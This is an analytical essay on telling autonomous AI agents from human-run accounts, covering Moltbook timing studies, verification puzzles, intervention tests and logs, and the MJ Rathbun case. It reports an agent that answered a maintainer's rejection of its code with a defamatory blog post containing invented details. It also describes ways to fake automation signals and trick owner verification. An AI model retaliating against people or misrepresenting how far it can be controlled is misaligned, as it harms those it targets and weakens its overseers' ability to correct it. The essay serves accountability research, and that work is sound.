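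The outage may have raised many scores. Li describes removing only gaps shorter than one second, so the long silence apparently counted as an ordinary gap between posts. An agent that posts exactly every four hours for a fortnight, apart from one 44-hour break, has 73 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44. The mean gap is about 4.5 hours and the standard deviation about 4.6, so the agent scores 1.02 and counts as human-influenced. With a 68-hour break, it scores 1.56.

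This could explain the result that Li relies on most. Accounts that posted within hours of the restart had probably been active before the outage, so their records included the long break and would tend to score as irregular whoever ran them. Accounts that joined later had no such break. The break would also help explain why, when Li scored shorter periods separately, autonomous accounts made up 47.9% of those active on February 3–6 and 39.3% on February 7–10, but only 15.3% for the whole fortnight. Li attributes the difference to longer periods revealing more irregularity, which may also be true.

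The same caution applies to Luo and colleagues' study of how agents resemble their owners. They removed accounts whose timing looked human, but some of those may have been agents that nobody was prompting.

### Too fast to type

Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the gaps between all posts and comments by the 100 most active accounts that were still running at the end of a 40-day period. With a cut-off of 0.7, 99 of the 100 posted irregularly. They were also plainly automated. Their median gaps were all under four minutes, and one account published 58,995 items with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Programs like these send a batch of comments and then pause, which makes the gaps very uneven.

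Li counted only posts, so we can't tell from this how many of the irregular accounts in Li's study were automated. But irregular timing clearly isn't enough to show that a person is at work.

Lewis used posting speed instead of regularity to study three accounts from Moltbook's first twelve days. The busiest, eudaemon_0, published 6,224 comments in eleven days, about one every two and a half minutes. Nearly a fifth appeared within a second of the previous one, and two comments of 704 and 763 characters appeared less than a millisecond apart. Ronin published 522 items, 34 of them less than a second after the previous one. The third account, void_watcher, published only 34 items in the dataset, nearly all within about eight hours.

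No one types 763 characters in a thousandth of a second, so a program must have sent these comments. Speed alone doesn't show when they were written, because a person could spend an hour on two long comments and have a program send both at once. The best evidence on this point comes from void_watcher, whose post about an invented language drew comments from three other accounts. Less than three and a half minutes after the first comment, void_watcher posted replies to all three within about a second of each other, and each reply addressed the comment it answered.

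Nobody could have prepared those replies in advance, which rules out a script posting from a fixed list. A person would have struggled to type three such replies in the time, but an operator could have pasted the comments into a chatbot and had a program send the results. An operator could do this for one burst of three replies, but would find it much harder to keep up eudaemon_0's rate for eleven days.

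Evidence of this kind applies to the comments it comes from, but not necessarily to the rest of the account. Lewis acknowledges that void_watcher's long essays have no machine signature, so an operator could dictate the essays and leave the replies to the agent. Speed also can't show what an agent's standing instructions contain. Alexander noticed that eudaemon_0 kept campaigning for private messaging between agents, and that its user had made the messaging app it preferred. An agent could comment equally fast whether it had been told to promote the app or had come to like it through its work.

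Timing can also link accounts to each other. Li found four accounts that had written nearly a third of the comments collected up to February 5. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Such a short gap strongly suggests shared control. However, their comments were more varied than usual, which Li took to mean either several operators or deliberately varied prompts.

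*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) looked for automation in a similar way on a marketplace where AI agents hire people for small jobs. People can also use access keys to post offers through the programming interface, so an offer posted that way may not come from an AI. The study therefore looked for rapid bursts, reused templates and addresses where the site could send automatic replies. One account posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds. But a simple script with no AI model could leave all three signs.

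Timing mostly helps with one of the five questions, what started the run. Posts at even intervals, day and night for a week, point to a timer. Very fast posting shows that a program sent the posts, and fast replies that fit what others have just said show that something read the thread, which bears on what chose the content. None of this shows who set the aim. Timing is also easy to fake. A person can schedule handwritten posts every four hours, and a programmer can add random delays so that a bot looks human. Posting at machine speed takes software, but anyone can get it.

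### The lobster puzzle

Moltbook has its own test, which reverses the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Before a post becomes public, the sender has to solve a short sum about lobsters, written in words with scrambled capitals and stray punctuation. The test is meant to be one that a language model can answer within the time allowed and a person can't. But people can read the puzzle easily, and *moltbook-verify*, a program that uses fixed rules and no language model, passes about 70% of the time.

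The test also rejects machines. Moltbook briefly suspended eudaemon_0 for failing a challenge, although the account's timing is some of the best evidence of automation on the site.

According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the puzzle first appeared in the instruction file on February 25. In the following week, daily posts rose from about 12,000 to 32,000, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The same update also loosened Moltbook's rules on following other accounts, so the puzzle may not have caused the increase, but it evidently didn't keep spam out.

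Even if only a language model could solve the puzzle, an operator could still type the post and have a model do the sum. A correct answer shows that something capable of solving the puzzle was available when the post went out, but it doesn't settle any of the five questions about the post itself.

### Real causes and real effects

Alexander proposed testing whether Moltbook's agents were only playing a part by comparing their posts with events outside the forum, rather than by asking whether the agents were conscious. A post has real causes if it describes a real situation that led to the post. If an agent complains that its owner makes it work on a tedious cryptocurrency site, we can check whether it is working on one, and whether it complains more when the code has more bugs. A post has real effects if it changes what happens elsewhere. If agents start a religion that forbids using software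 tools on the Sabbath, and their owners' projects are then held up one day a week, the religion is real in the sense that matters to Alexander.

This works even for claims about feelings. If the agent says it hates cryptocurrency work, its owner can later let it choose between a cryptocurrency site and an online shop. If it avoids the cryptocurrency site, "annoyed" is a reasonable summary of its state, whether or not it feels anything.

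After Moltbook's first weekend, Alexander judged it "not too real yet". Agents had announced many projects and abandoned nearly all of them. One agent thanked another for a new way of working and claimed to have previously spent weeks debating software designs, which was impossible because agents of its type had existed for only a few weeks. But at least one agent seems to have written a product review for a dollar in cryptocurrency and been paid. Alexander thought the projects failed largely because the models of the time could manage only tasks that take a person about four hours, and he expected the forum to become more real as the models improved.

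Three agents had also talked of a strike on March 1, and Alexander said that even a small one would change his mind. Posts per day fell by 48% around that date. But Zerhoudi and colleagues trace the fall to a new version of Moltbook's instruction file, with an instruction not to post merely because some time had passed, so the fall may not be evidence of a strike.

Alexander's test is more useful for the question about content than for the other four. If an agent's complaints match bugs that its operator hasn't seen, the content probably comes from the agent's own work. If the operator has seen them, the test can't tell the arrangements apart, because the operator could type a truthful complaint into a posting script or ask a chatbot to write one. Effects are even weaker evidence of the source, since a religion that a person invented as a joke might still stop agents from working on Saturdays.

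An operator could also fake success on both counts by reading the list of bugs before writing the complaint, or by building the memory software an agent had promised and crediting the agent. Alexander thought every project that agents had actually built showed signs of human help.

To find out who set the aims, Alexander looked for operators who had published their prompts. Of the four accounts with a known prompt, most had been told something like "go viral" or "be crazy". Prompts like these, unlike "start a religion", let the agent choose its subject. But four is a small sample, and operators whose prompts dictated the details had more reason not to publish them.

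### Changing what one party knows

An investigator can learn more by changing something and seeing whether the posts change. The message-passing test for facilitated communication gives the typist and the helper different information, and an investigator can do the same with an operator and a model.

Suppose an operator agrees to spend two days without a phone or computer. During that time, the investigator starts several Moltbook threads on subjects nobody could have foreseen, such as a lost hard disk that held recordings of a village choir. If the account replies with a remark about the choir, neither the operator nor a list of posts written beforehand can have supplied it. If the account keeps posting but never mentions the new threads, a posting script is more likely.

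If the forum helps, the test can be run while the operator is online. Moltbook could show a thread about lost wedding photographs to people who visit the website, and send a version about lost tax records to accounts that request the same thread with an access key. The subject mentioned in the reply shows which version its content depended on.

| What the investigator does | Posting script | Agent loop | Hand relay |
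|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the operator offline for two days | Posts continue | Posts continue | Posts stop |
| Also starts unforeseeable threads | No reply to them | May reply | No reply to them |
| Shows the website and the key different versions | Mentions neither | Mentions the key's version | Mentions the website's version |

Silence is weak evidence, because agents ignore most of what they read. An agent that answers one new thread in five would ignore ten in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107), so the investigator needs many threads. A mixed arrangement, such as a script that sends each new thread to a model with a fixed request for a friendly comment, would give the same results as an agent loop in all three rows. To tell them apart, the investigator could post a thread that calls for a different kind of action, such as opening a link to make sense of the question, which the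 loop can do but the script can't.

If the operator replaces the model and keeps everything else the same, a change in phrasing but not in subject suggests that the wording came from the model and the subject from somewhere else. Rewriting SOUL.md and watching whether the account's goals change tests whether the operator's standing instructions set them. Both tests need many runs. Slipping in a remark with the operator's home address, as in the test for a hand relay, shows whether anyone checks posts before release.

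Moltbook has run a few such experiments by accident. The most useful came at the start of March, when Moltbook used a new instruction file to ask agents to post less but, as far as the researchers report, didn't force them to. A posting script that never reads the file would have kept posting at the same rate, and so would most people typing posts by hand. The drop from about 34,000 posts a day to 18,000 is therefore some evidence that many accounts were passing the forum's instructions to a model. However, Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after the change, and total volume can't show which accounts responded. Moltbook's limits on new accounts are weaker evidence of who was posting, because an enforced limit restricts scripts and people as much as agents.

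Intervention tests are harder to fake than timing, but they depend on the investigator controlling what each party knows. An operator who is supposed to be offline could have a friend at the keyboard. One who suspects that the website and the key receive different versions could read both. An operator could also run a real agent loop for the two days of the test, then go back to typing. Surprise tests reduce that risk, but an operator has to consent to being kept offline. Nor can a test reproduce the conditions in which an earlier post appeared.

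### Logs and signatures

With a complete log, a reader could answer more of the five questions than with any other kind of evidence. For the two o'clock run that produced the sentence about backups, the log would record every step from the timer's signal to the model's command to publish, so a reader could see what started the run and where the wording came from. The prompt would show how much of the content the operator had specified, and SOUL.md as it stood that day would show much of the aim. If the software required approval, the log would record whether someone gave it.

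The log is usually on the operator's own computer, so the operator can edit or withhold it. The operator can also stay in the background, as in the case of MJ Rathbun, so that outsiders don't know whom to ask for it. If the operator orders the agent to post a dictated sentence and then deletes only that order, every remaining line is genuine, but the agent appears to have acted unprompted. The log therefore has to cover more than one run. It must include earlier conversations and every change to the standing instructions, because any of these might contain the order.

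Publishing a fingerprint of the log each day would make later edits detectable. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. A matching fingerprint shows only that the log hasn't changed since the fingerprint was published, not that the log was accurate to begin with.

Digital signatures have a similar limit. An agent's software can sign each post with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the text. BOTCHA, a project that provides identity checks for AI agents, uses keys this way to establish that an agent is the same one as in an earlier session. This helps against impostors, but a person who has the key can sign a typed sentence as easily as a program can. BOTCHA also sells a pass that requires no puzzle for a tenth of a cent, which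 shows only that someone or something paid.

Moltbook's check on owners failed in a related way. An account on the forum claimed to be Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and passed verification because the real Grok account on X had published the required post. A person later admitted to setting this up with a trick. Alexander guessed that asking Grok to repeat the verification message might have been enough. Grok may even have composed the sentence that contained the confirmation, but it wasn't running the Moltbook account.

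Records from the company that runs the model would be harder for an operator to alter. If the company keeps prompts and replies, it could confirm that its model wrote the sentence about backups at two o'clock, after receiving the thread about the hard disk. It would need to check the prompt as well as the reply, because an operator can type a sentence and ask the model to repeat it. If the model runs on the operator's own machine, the operator controls any such records. The company's records also end at the model's reply, so they can't show whether a program sent it straight to the forum or a person read it first and pasted it in.

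## Who is responsible when the operator stays in the background

The person who ran the agent "MJ Rathbun" came forward anonymously and did not publish full logs. Outsiders know the case from the agent's public activity, the operator's own account and four blog posts by the programmer the agent attacked.

### The rejected code and the article

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster, using the code-sharing site GitHub. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, explains that matplotlib accepts new code only if a human who understands it is involved. He recognised the account as an AI agent and closed the request. He had also set the task aside as practice for beginners, and says that writing it up took longer than making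 the change would have.

The agent replied on GitHub with a link to an article on its own blog and the advice "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The article was about 1,100 words long and named Shambaugh in its title. It used his past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, claimed that he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology, but the article stayed up and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link directly to its blog.

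Shambaugh thought it likely that no human had told the agent to do this. Willison found that plausible for an OpenClaw agent, but noted that an operator could easily prompt one to do the same. Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting on Schneier (2026), *Malicious AI*, objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

Shambaugh then collected the account's GitHub activity, using a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had shown him. He found that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a long break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the article eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, since hardly anyone types for that long, but it would have looked the same if an operator had sent one message in the eighth hour telling the agent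 to retaliate.

### What the operator said

The operator got in touch in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*, and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. In the account Shambaugh quotes, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, set its own reminders for nearly everything, and blog often, so that the operator could read the blog instead of answering messages. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched it between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

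When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went out. (In one line of the account, as written, the operator admits to telling the agent what to say, but the denials around it suggest a missing "not".) After the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator only told it to act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator didn't explain why. It stopped appearing on GitHub after Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down.

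The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. It calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech, not let humans or AI intimidate it, and not be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the tricks people use to get round a model's safety training. The operator couldn't say when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added. Some lines contain a person's spelling mistakes and others read like a model's work, so a person and a model may both have written it. A copy on the agent's blog matched except for some missing lines at the end, but the operator could also post to that blog, so the match is little evidence that the published file is genuine.

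Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a person writing the article or prompting a chatbot by hand. Much of his evidence is about the wording. The agent produced long, researched posts faster than a person could, in a style typical of AI, while the operator's message had spelling errors and curly apostrophes that the agent's posts lacked. This is strong evidence against a human writer, but a model given a one-line order would have produced the same text at the same speed. Choosing between the first two possibilities therefore depends largely on how far we believe the operator.

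| | Most likely answer | Evidence apart from the operator's word |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the aim? | The operator set the general aim of fixing scientific software and blogging about it. Nobody ordered the attack. | The account's other activity fits the general aim. There is none that nobody ordered the attack. |
| What started this run? | A reminder that the agent had set for itself, or the closing of its request | 59 hours of regular activity |
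| What chose the content? | The model, under the influence of SOUL.md | Very little |
| What produced the wording? | The model | The speed, the style and the invented details |
| Could a person stop it before release? | Yes, by requiring approval or by watching. The operator did neither. | None that the operator hadn't read it |

### Whether it matters who gave the order

Shambaugh called the difference between attacks by people directing agents and attacks by poorly supervised agents "a distinction with little difference". If someone ordered this one, a single person with a hundred agents could smear thousands of people without being found. If nobody did, ordinary software will attack a person who stands in its way. A reader who signed as "ag" disagreed, saying that blurring the distinction lets people pass off deliberate abuse as an innocent error.

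Shambaugh is right about the harm he suffered, since the article did the same damage to his reputation whoever thought of it. He is less clearly right about future harm, because an unprompted attack requires only a careless operator, and there may be far more careless operators than people who want to hurt somebody. The remedies also differ, because an approval step would have stopped an attack the operator didn't want, but not one the operator had asked for.

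The operator's blame depends heavily on whether they ordered the article. If they did, they ran a deliberate smear campaign under a false name. If they didn't, they were careless in setting the agent up, and then left a false article about a real person online.

Depending on which version is true, the case also shows either that a model complied with a request to attack someone or that it came up with the attack itself. Shambaugh thinks even compliance would be notable, because ChatGPT and Claude refuse such requests on their own websites. The reader doubted that a refusal would stop an operator, who could ask instead for an emotional reply to discrimination. In either version, the operator switched between models, so nobody outside knows which one wrote the article, and it is poor evidence about any particular model. Shambaugh grants that the exact degree of autonomy interests safety researchers.

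### A later act that breaks the chain

If the operator told the truth, the operator started the agent and the agent wrote the attack. Did the operator then cause the attack? Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) raise the legal version of this question in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, asking whether a developer or user can escape liability by saying that the machine acted on its own.

The best-known account of such chains is H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959). In their example, one man drops a lighted cigarette in some bracken, and the small fire is about to go out when a second man deliberately pours petrol on it. The forest burns down. Hart and Honoré held that the second man, not the first, caused the forest fire, because a free, deliberate and informed act, intended to produce the harm, normally breaks the chain leading back to anyone earlier. An ordinary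 breeze that spreads the fire doesn't break the chain, and in general neither does the act of someone who is too young to understand, is acting under threat or doesn't know the facts.

The operator's responsibility therefore depends on whether the agent is more like the man with the petrol or more like the breeze. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, would put it with the breeze. A language model computes probabilities for what comes next and then samples from them. Keshet argues that this random step is not a choice, and that the model neither acts for reasons nor owns its outputs as commitments. If that is right, the causal chain runs through the model to the operator, so insisting that the model is only a tool weakens the operator's defence.

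Someone with a broader view of agency, such as Dennett's, could answer that the model did act for reasons. That still wouldn't make the act free and informed in the sense Hart and Honoré needed, and they recognised other ways to be responsible that don't require an unbroken causal chain. Someone who persuades another person to do harm shares responsibility for it, even though the other person acts voluntarily. Someone who carelessly gives another person the opportunity to do harm may also share responsibility, as when a decorator goes out, leaves the client's front door unlocked and a thief walks in. An operator who tells an agent not to stand down and gives it a blog has done something like both.

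The operator's best remaining defence is coincidence. Hart and Honoré allowed that an extraordinary event can break a causal chain even when no voluntary act intervenes, as when a falling tree kills the victim of a minor assault on the way to hospital. But a nasty post about a maintainer is hardly extraordinary from an agent with strong opinions, a blog and instructions to write about its dealings with maintainers. If the agent itself added the most combative lines to SOUL.md, the operator didn't choose them, but did let the agent rewrite the file and then lost track of what was in it.

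### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. He starts from the premise that responsibility requires control, which means a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives. A manufacturer passes control to the operator through a manual that specifies what the machine will do. If a candle burns down your house in the ordinary way, you are responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is.

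Matthias then imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns to choose its route from stored pictures of the ground it has crossed, each with a note of how hard that stretch was to cross. It drives into a hole. The operator gave no command to go there, the programmer's method was sound, and the decision depended on experience the vehicle gathered after landing. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a costly meeting. Matthias concludes that as machines change their own rules in use, there will be more and more actions that nobody controls well enough to be responsible for.

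An OpenClaw agent fits the description, since it can rewrite its own instructions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents in general, because no user, developer or deployer fully controls them. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives an everyday example in which a user asks the agent to organise project materials and send an update, and a confidential file goes to the wrong people. The fault might lie in the vague request, the model's plan, the plug-in that fetched the files or the settings that allowed the message.

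One objection is that requiring complete control is too demanding. A dog's owner can't predict which visitor it will bite, but we still hold the owner responsible for letting a bad-tempered dog off the lead. The owner only needs to foresee the kind of harm. Although MJ Rathbun's operator could not have predicted an article about Shambaugh, they could have predicted that an unsupervised agent might publish something false or insulting about someone. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings. His learning machines leave a responsibility gap only where everyone took reasonable care, and the operator's account describes very little care.

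Other philosophers think there is too much responsibility in such cases, not too little. In the confidential-file case, the user, the plug-in's author and whoever chose the settings may each have done something wrong, and sharing responsibility doesn't entirely relieve any of them of it. Santoni de Sio and a co-author (2021) take responsibility gaps more seriously, but propose to close them by designing systems that stay responsive to human reasons and that people are able to oversee.

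In the Rathbun case, the gap was instead in accountability. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) cites a distinction between responsibility, which concerns personal culpability, and accountability, which concerns outside scrutiny, including having to explain oneself and face sanctions. The operator was responsible for a good deal but accountable to nobody. The attack contained AI-generated falsehoods about Shambaugh, and so did an article about it on the news site *Ars Technica*, which included quotations from him that an AI tool had made up. Because the article, unlike the attack, had a name behind it, readers knew whom to complain to. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility.

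In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) drew up 20 conditions under which nobody can be held to account, however hard people try, unless the arrangement itself changes. They found 17 of them in OpenClaw, using its documentation, a security analysis and Shambaugh's report. Some of their findings seem too strong. They count the speed of the attack as a condition because it went from code request to publication faster than anyone could intervene, but an approval step would have held it back at any speed. They also say the agent passed for human, although Shambaugh had identified it as an AI and the agent's article complained of prejudice against AI agents. These objections don't affect their more basic point that for over a week the agent was the only party anyone could see, and it could not pay damages or suffer a penalty.

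Registration might help. AI Frontiers describes proposals to tie each agent's actions to a registered identity, because people harmed by an untraceable agent have no recourse. This would do nothing to close a true responsibility gap, but it would have given Shambaugh someone to contact. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the harder possibility that an agent may have no human operator, in which case a register could show only that no operator exists.

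### Blaming the nearest human

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation and its designers. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators in the control room shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But a valve had jammed open, and the controls had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the filter that set off the accident. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she complains that the coverage picked out those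 mistakes and left out most of what had caused them.

MJ Rathbun's operator had plenty of control over the agent, since an operator can delete an article, withdraw an access key or switch the agent off. In a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent claimed that an operator can do little beyond adding a note to its prompt. It also wrote that a boss who objects only afterwards bears less responsibility than one who urges restraint beforehand, when the reverse is true. Still, blaming the operator alone would leave out whoever trained a model that would write such an article, and OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, which describes each agent as "becoming someone" and invites it to edit the file.

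An employee who has to approve 400 of an agent's posts a day is a better candidate for a crumple zone. Reading them at one minute each would take nearly seven hours. When a false accusation gets through, the employee will be on record as having approved it, although the employer made careful checking impossible.

### One third each

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, proposes a way to measure each person's part in an outcome when several are involved. Each cause gets a score of 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any one supporter could have reversed the result, so *k* is 0 and each supporter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so each scores 1/6.

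Suppose a company's agent may publish a post once any one of three reviewers approves it, and all three approve an attack like the one on Shambaugh. Each reviewer's approval would have been decisive only if the other two had refused, so *k* is 2 and each reviewer scores 1/3. If the company had required two approvals, one colleague's refusal would have made a reviewer's approval decisive, and each would score 1/2. If it had required all three, each would score 1. A stricter rule raises the score of everyone who approves, and the scores don't have to add up to 1.

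The measure doesn't depend on what the reviewers knew or wanted. One may have approved the post in order to hurt Shambaugh, another without reading it, and the third because a software fault showed her a different text. All three score 1/3. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a second measure, the degree of blame, which is the average score a person should have expected before acting. A reviewer who knows what the post says, and thinks each colleague equally likely to approve or refuse, expects two other approvals with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/2 and none with probability 1/4. Under the one-approval rule, her degree of blame is 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1 = 7/12, or about 0.58. The reviewer who saw the wrong text had no reason to expect an attack, so her degree of blame is about 0. For the reviewer who didn't read the post, we might use what he would have known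 if he had, as a court might with a doctor who failed to check a patient's blood pressure.

Neither measure covers intent or what else a person could have done, and Chockler and Halpern left both out on purpose. This matters in the Rathbun case, where the operator and Shambaugh both score 1, because there would have been no attack if the operator had never started the agent, and presumably none if Shambaugh had accepted the code. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) reviews a later refinement that takes account of what is normal. Closing a request that breaks a project's rules is normal, while leaving an agent to publish unchecked articles about people arguably isn't, which gives us a reason to single out the operator.

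### The operator's part in each arrangement

If the same attack had come from a posting script, the operator would have written it, known what it said and meant to publish it. The operator would clearly be the only one responsible, even if the script sent it while they were asleep. An operator who relayed the attack by hand after reading it is about as responsible as the author of a script. One who pasted it in unread was reckless, because reading it would have taken a few minutes.

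The operator of an agent loop can be less responsible for what the agent publishes because they know less about it in advance and may not want it. They may not even know that the article exists. But an operator who had perfected the attack on sample threads beforehand would be as responsible for it as for a scripted attack. The agent's operational independence doesn't by itself reduce the operator's responsibility, since a posting script also runs without help and its operator is fully responsible.

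The agent's independence was also the operator's choice. An operator who could have required approval for any post about a named person, but instead told the agent to stop asking, can't offer their own ignorance as much of an excuse. An operator who set up that approval step, tested it and read the agent's blog every evening, but whose agent still published an attack because of an unknown software fault, deserves far less blame, even if the two agents ran unattended for equally long stretches.

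An operator's responsibility can also grow after the agent has acted. Before the article appeared, MJ Rathbun's operator could at most have guessed that something like it might happen. Once the agent had reported the reaction, the operator had every reason to read the article and could have taken it down. Over the six days after publication, ignorance becomes a weaker explanation for the operator's conduct, regardless of who chose the article's words.

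## Whether a clear line can be drawn

Blame comes in degrees, but some decisions about an account are yes or no. A forum has to admit the account or block it, and a law that makes bots identify themselves either applies to it or doesn't. These decisions seem to need a line between accounts that an AI runs by itself and accounts that a person runs, but a short series of small changes leads from one kind to the other.

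### Eight accounts

Imagine eight accounts that post remarks about computing. Each differs from the one before it in a single respect.

| Account | What is different |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator thinks of each remark, types it and posts it by hand |
| 2 | A chatbot words the operator's point, and the operator reads the result before posting it |
| 3 | The chatbot chooses the point as well |
| 4 | The operator stops reading the drafts and pastes them in unread |
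| 5 | A program does the pasting when the operator presses a button |
| 6 | A timer replaces the button |
| 7 | The model can read the forum and decide what to do there, including nothing; the operator looks at the account every evening |
| 8 | The operator stops looking, for months |

Someone who thinks there is no real difference between people and agents online could argue as follows:

1. Account 1 is not an AI acting on its own.
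2. None of the changes is big enough to turn an account that isn't an AI acting on its own into one that is. A timer in place of a button, for instance, can hardly matter that much.
3. So Account 8 is not an AI acting on its own either.

The same reasoning works backwards. If Account 8 is an AI acting on its own, and no single change is big enough to matter, then Account 1, where a person types every word, is also an AI acting on its own. The two conclusions contradict each other, so the shared premise that no single change matters must be wrong.

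Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so a single grain ought to be a heap too. Philosophers disagree about where the argument fails. Timothy Williamson holds that one particular grain makes the difference and that we can't find out which. Kit Fine holds that "heap" can be made precise in many acceptable ways, and that which grain makes the difference depends on the way chosen. Others say that each removal makes "this is a heap" slightly less true, and that these losses add up. None of them concludes that heaps don't exist. Edmund Burke made the same point about day and night in 1770, when he wrote that nobody can draw a line between them, yet light and darkness are "upon the whole tolerably distinguishable".

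The eight accounts also make a poor sorites, because each step changes something people care about, while adding one grain of sand to a pile makes no noticeable difference. Whose words you are reading changes sharply between Accounts 1 and 2, whether a person checked the post changes between 3 and 4, and whether the account runs unattended changes between 5 and 6. People who draw the line in different places may therefore be answering different questions.

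There is real vagueness within the steps. If the operator of Account 3 spent sixty seconds on each draft, then fifty-nine, and so on down to none, no particular second would separate checking from not checking. A company that wanted its staff to check an agent's posts could still forbid them to approve a post in under twenty seconds. The rule would be a stipulation, like a voting age of 18. A fixed age is easy to verify and treats everyone alike, even though people don't become fit to vote overnight. The twenty-second rule would be a good one if it stopped most careless approvals, even though an employee could wait twenty seconds without reading the post.

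The posting script does not fit anywhere in the series, because its words come from a person, as in Account 1, and a timer sends them, as in Account 6. In the 1960s, the philosopher William Alston pointed out that some words are vague because they depend on a combination of features and nothing fixes how many are needed. His example was "religion", which we apply on the basis of rituals, sacred objects, a moral code, belief in gods and other features. "Acting on its own" seems to be vague in the same way, so even a perfectly placed cut-off on one scale would leave some accounts unclassified.

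### Four proposed lines

We can't reliably tell whether an AI acted on its own by checking whether a person did anything between the start of a run and the publication of the post. When people say a post went out while the operator slept, they roughly mean that no one did. But the posting script also meets this condition, and a person wrote every line of it. The condition also excludes agents for trivial reasons. If an operator types "thanks" halfway through an hour-long run, a person has done something before publication, even if the message changes nothing. We could ignore messages that make no difference, but then the criterion would be whether a person's action made a difference.

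Requiring that the model chose both whether to post and what to post excludes the script but allows a kind of human relay. Suppose an operator shows a chatbot the forum's front page every evening and asks whether it has anything to add. It usually declines, and when it doesn't, the operator pastes in exactly what it writes. The model has made both choices, but the account stops posting if the operator is ill. Account 6 could run unattended for a year, yet it fails the condition because a timer makes it post every day.

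A moderator cannot identify an autonomous agent just by asking whether a person approved the item. If a program posts the wind speed from a sensor every hour, nobody approves "12 knots, gusting 20", but no model is involved either. Also requiring that a model wrote the text excludes this program, but still counts an operator who pastes in a model's drafts unread as an AI acting on its own.

A counterfactual test looks more promising, but it fails in both directions. It counts a post as the operator's if different wishes on the operator's part at that moment would have changed the post, and as the agent's own otherwise. Suppose the operator of the posting script changes their mind about backups while away from any computer. The script still posts the line at two, so the test wrongly counts it as not the operator's. Now suppose an operator watches an agent loop, ready to stop it, but finds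 the remark about backups harmless and does nothing. Had the operator wanted silence, there would have been no post, so the test assigns the remark to someone who contributed nothing to it. In 1969, Frankfurt described a similar bystander, who would step in if someone else were about to choose differently but never has to. He argued that the other person is still responsible for the act, because the bystander played no part in it.

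Applying the test to the moment when the operator wrote the instructions correctly attributes a posting script's posts to the operator. But it would also attribute almost everything an agent posts to its operator, because different instructions in SOUL.md would have led to different posts.

Requiring all four conditions together still doesn't work for every purpose. An operator might perfect an agent's insults on sample threads and leave it running. A month later, the agent posts an insult. Nobody intervenes, the model decides whether to post and what to write, nobody approves the insult, and the operator's wishes that afternoon make no difference. The agent meets all four conditions, yet the insult is exactly what the operator built it to produce. The combined test identifies accounts that run unattended on a model's choices, but it can't show that the people who set them up aren't responsible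 for the posts.

### Profiles and cut-offs

We could describe each account by the answers to the five questions about a post, or by scores on several dimensions, instead of drawing a line. Lassiter and Bent take this approach with "agenticness", the degree to which a system has the characteristics of an agent. Boddy and Joseph propose measuring and controlling such degrees from inside the model. They would train simple detectors on its internal activity, then use "sliders" to set its preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence from −1 to 1. They haven't yet shown that this works for agents.

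A profile is more informative than a verdict because it can record that the posting script and Account 8 both run unattended but get their words from different places. But a moderator can't half-block an account, so someone still has to decide which profiles are acceptable. Boddy and Joseph's own plans for regulators include limits on agency for particular industries and a ceiling for all systems. Setting one limit for the whole profile requires weighting its dimensions. With equal weights, an agent that scores 0.9 for independence and 0.1 for persistence has the same average as one that scores 0.5 for both, but a hospital worried about unsupervised actions would treat them differently. The hospital would do better to set a limit for each dimension.

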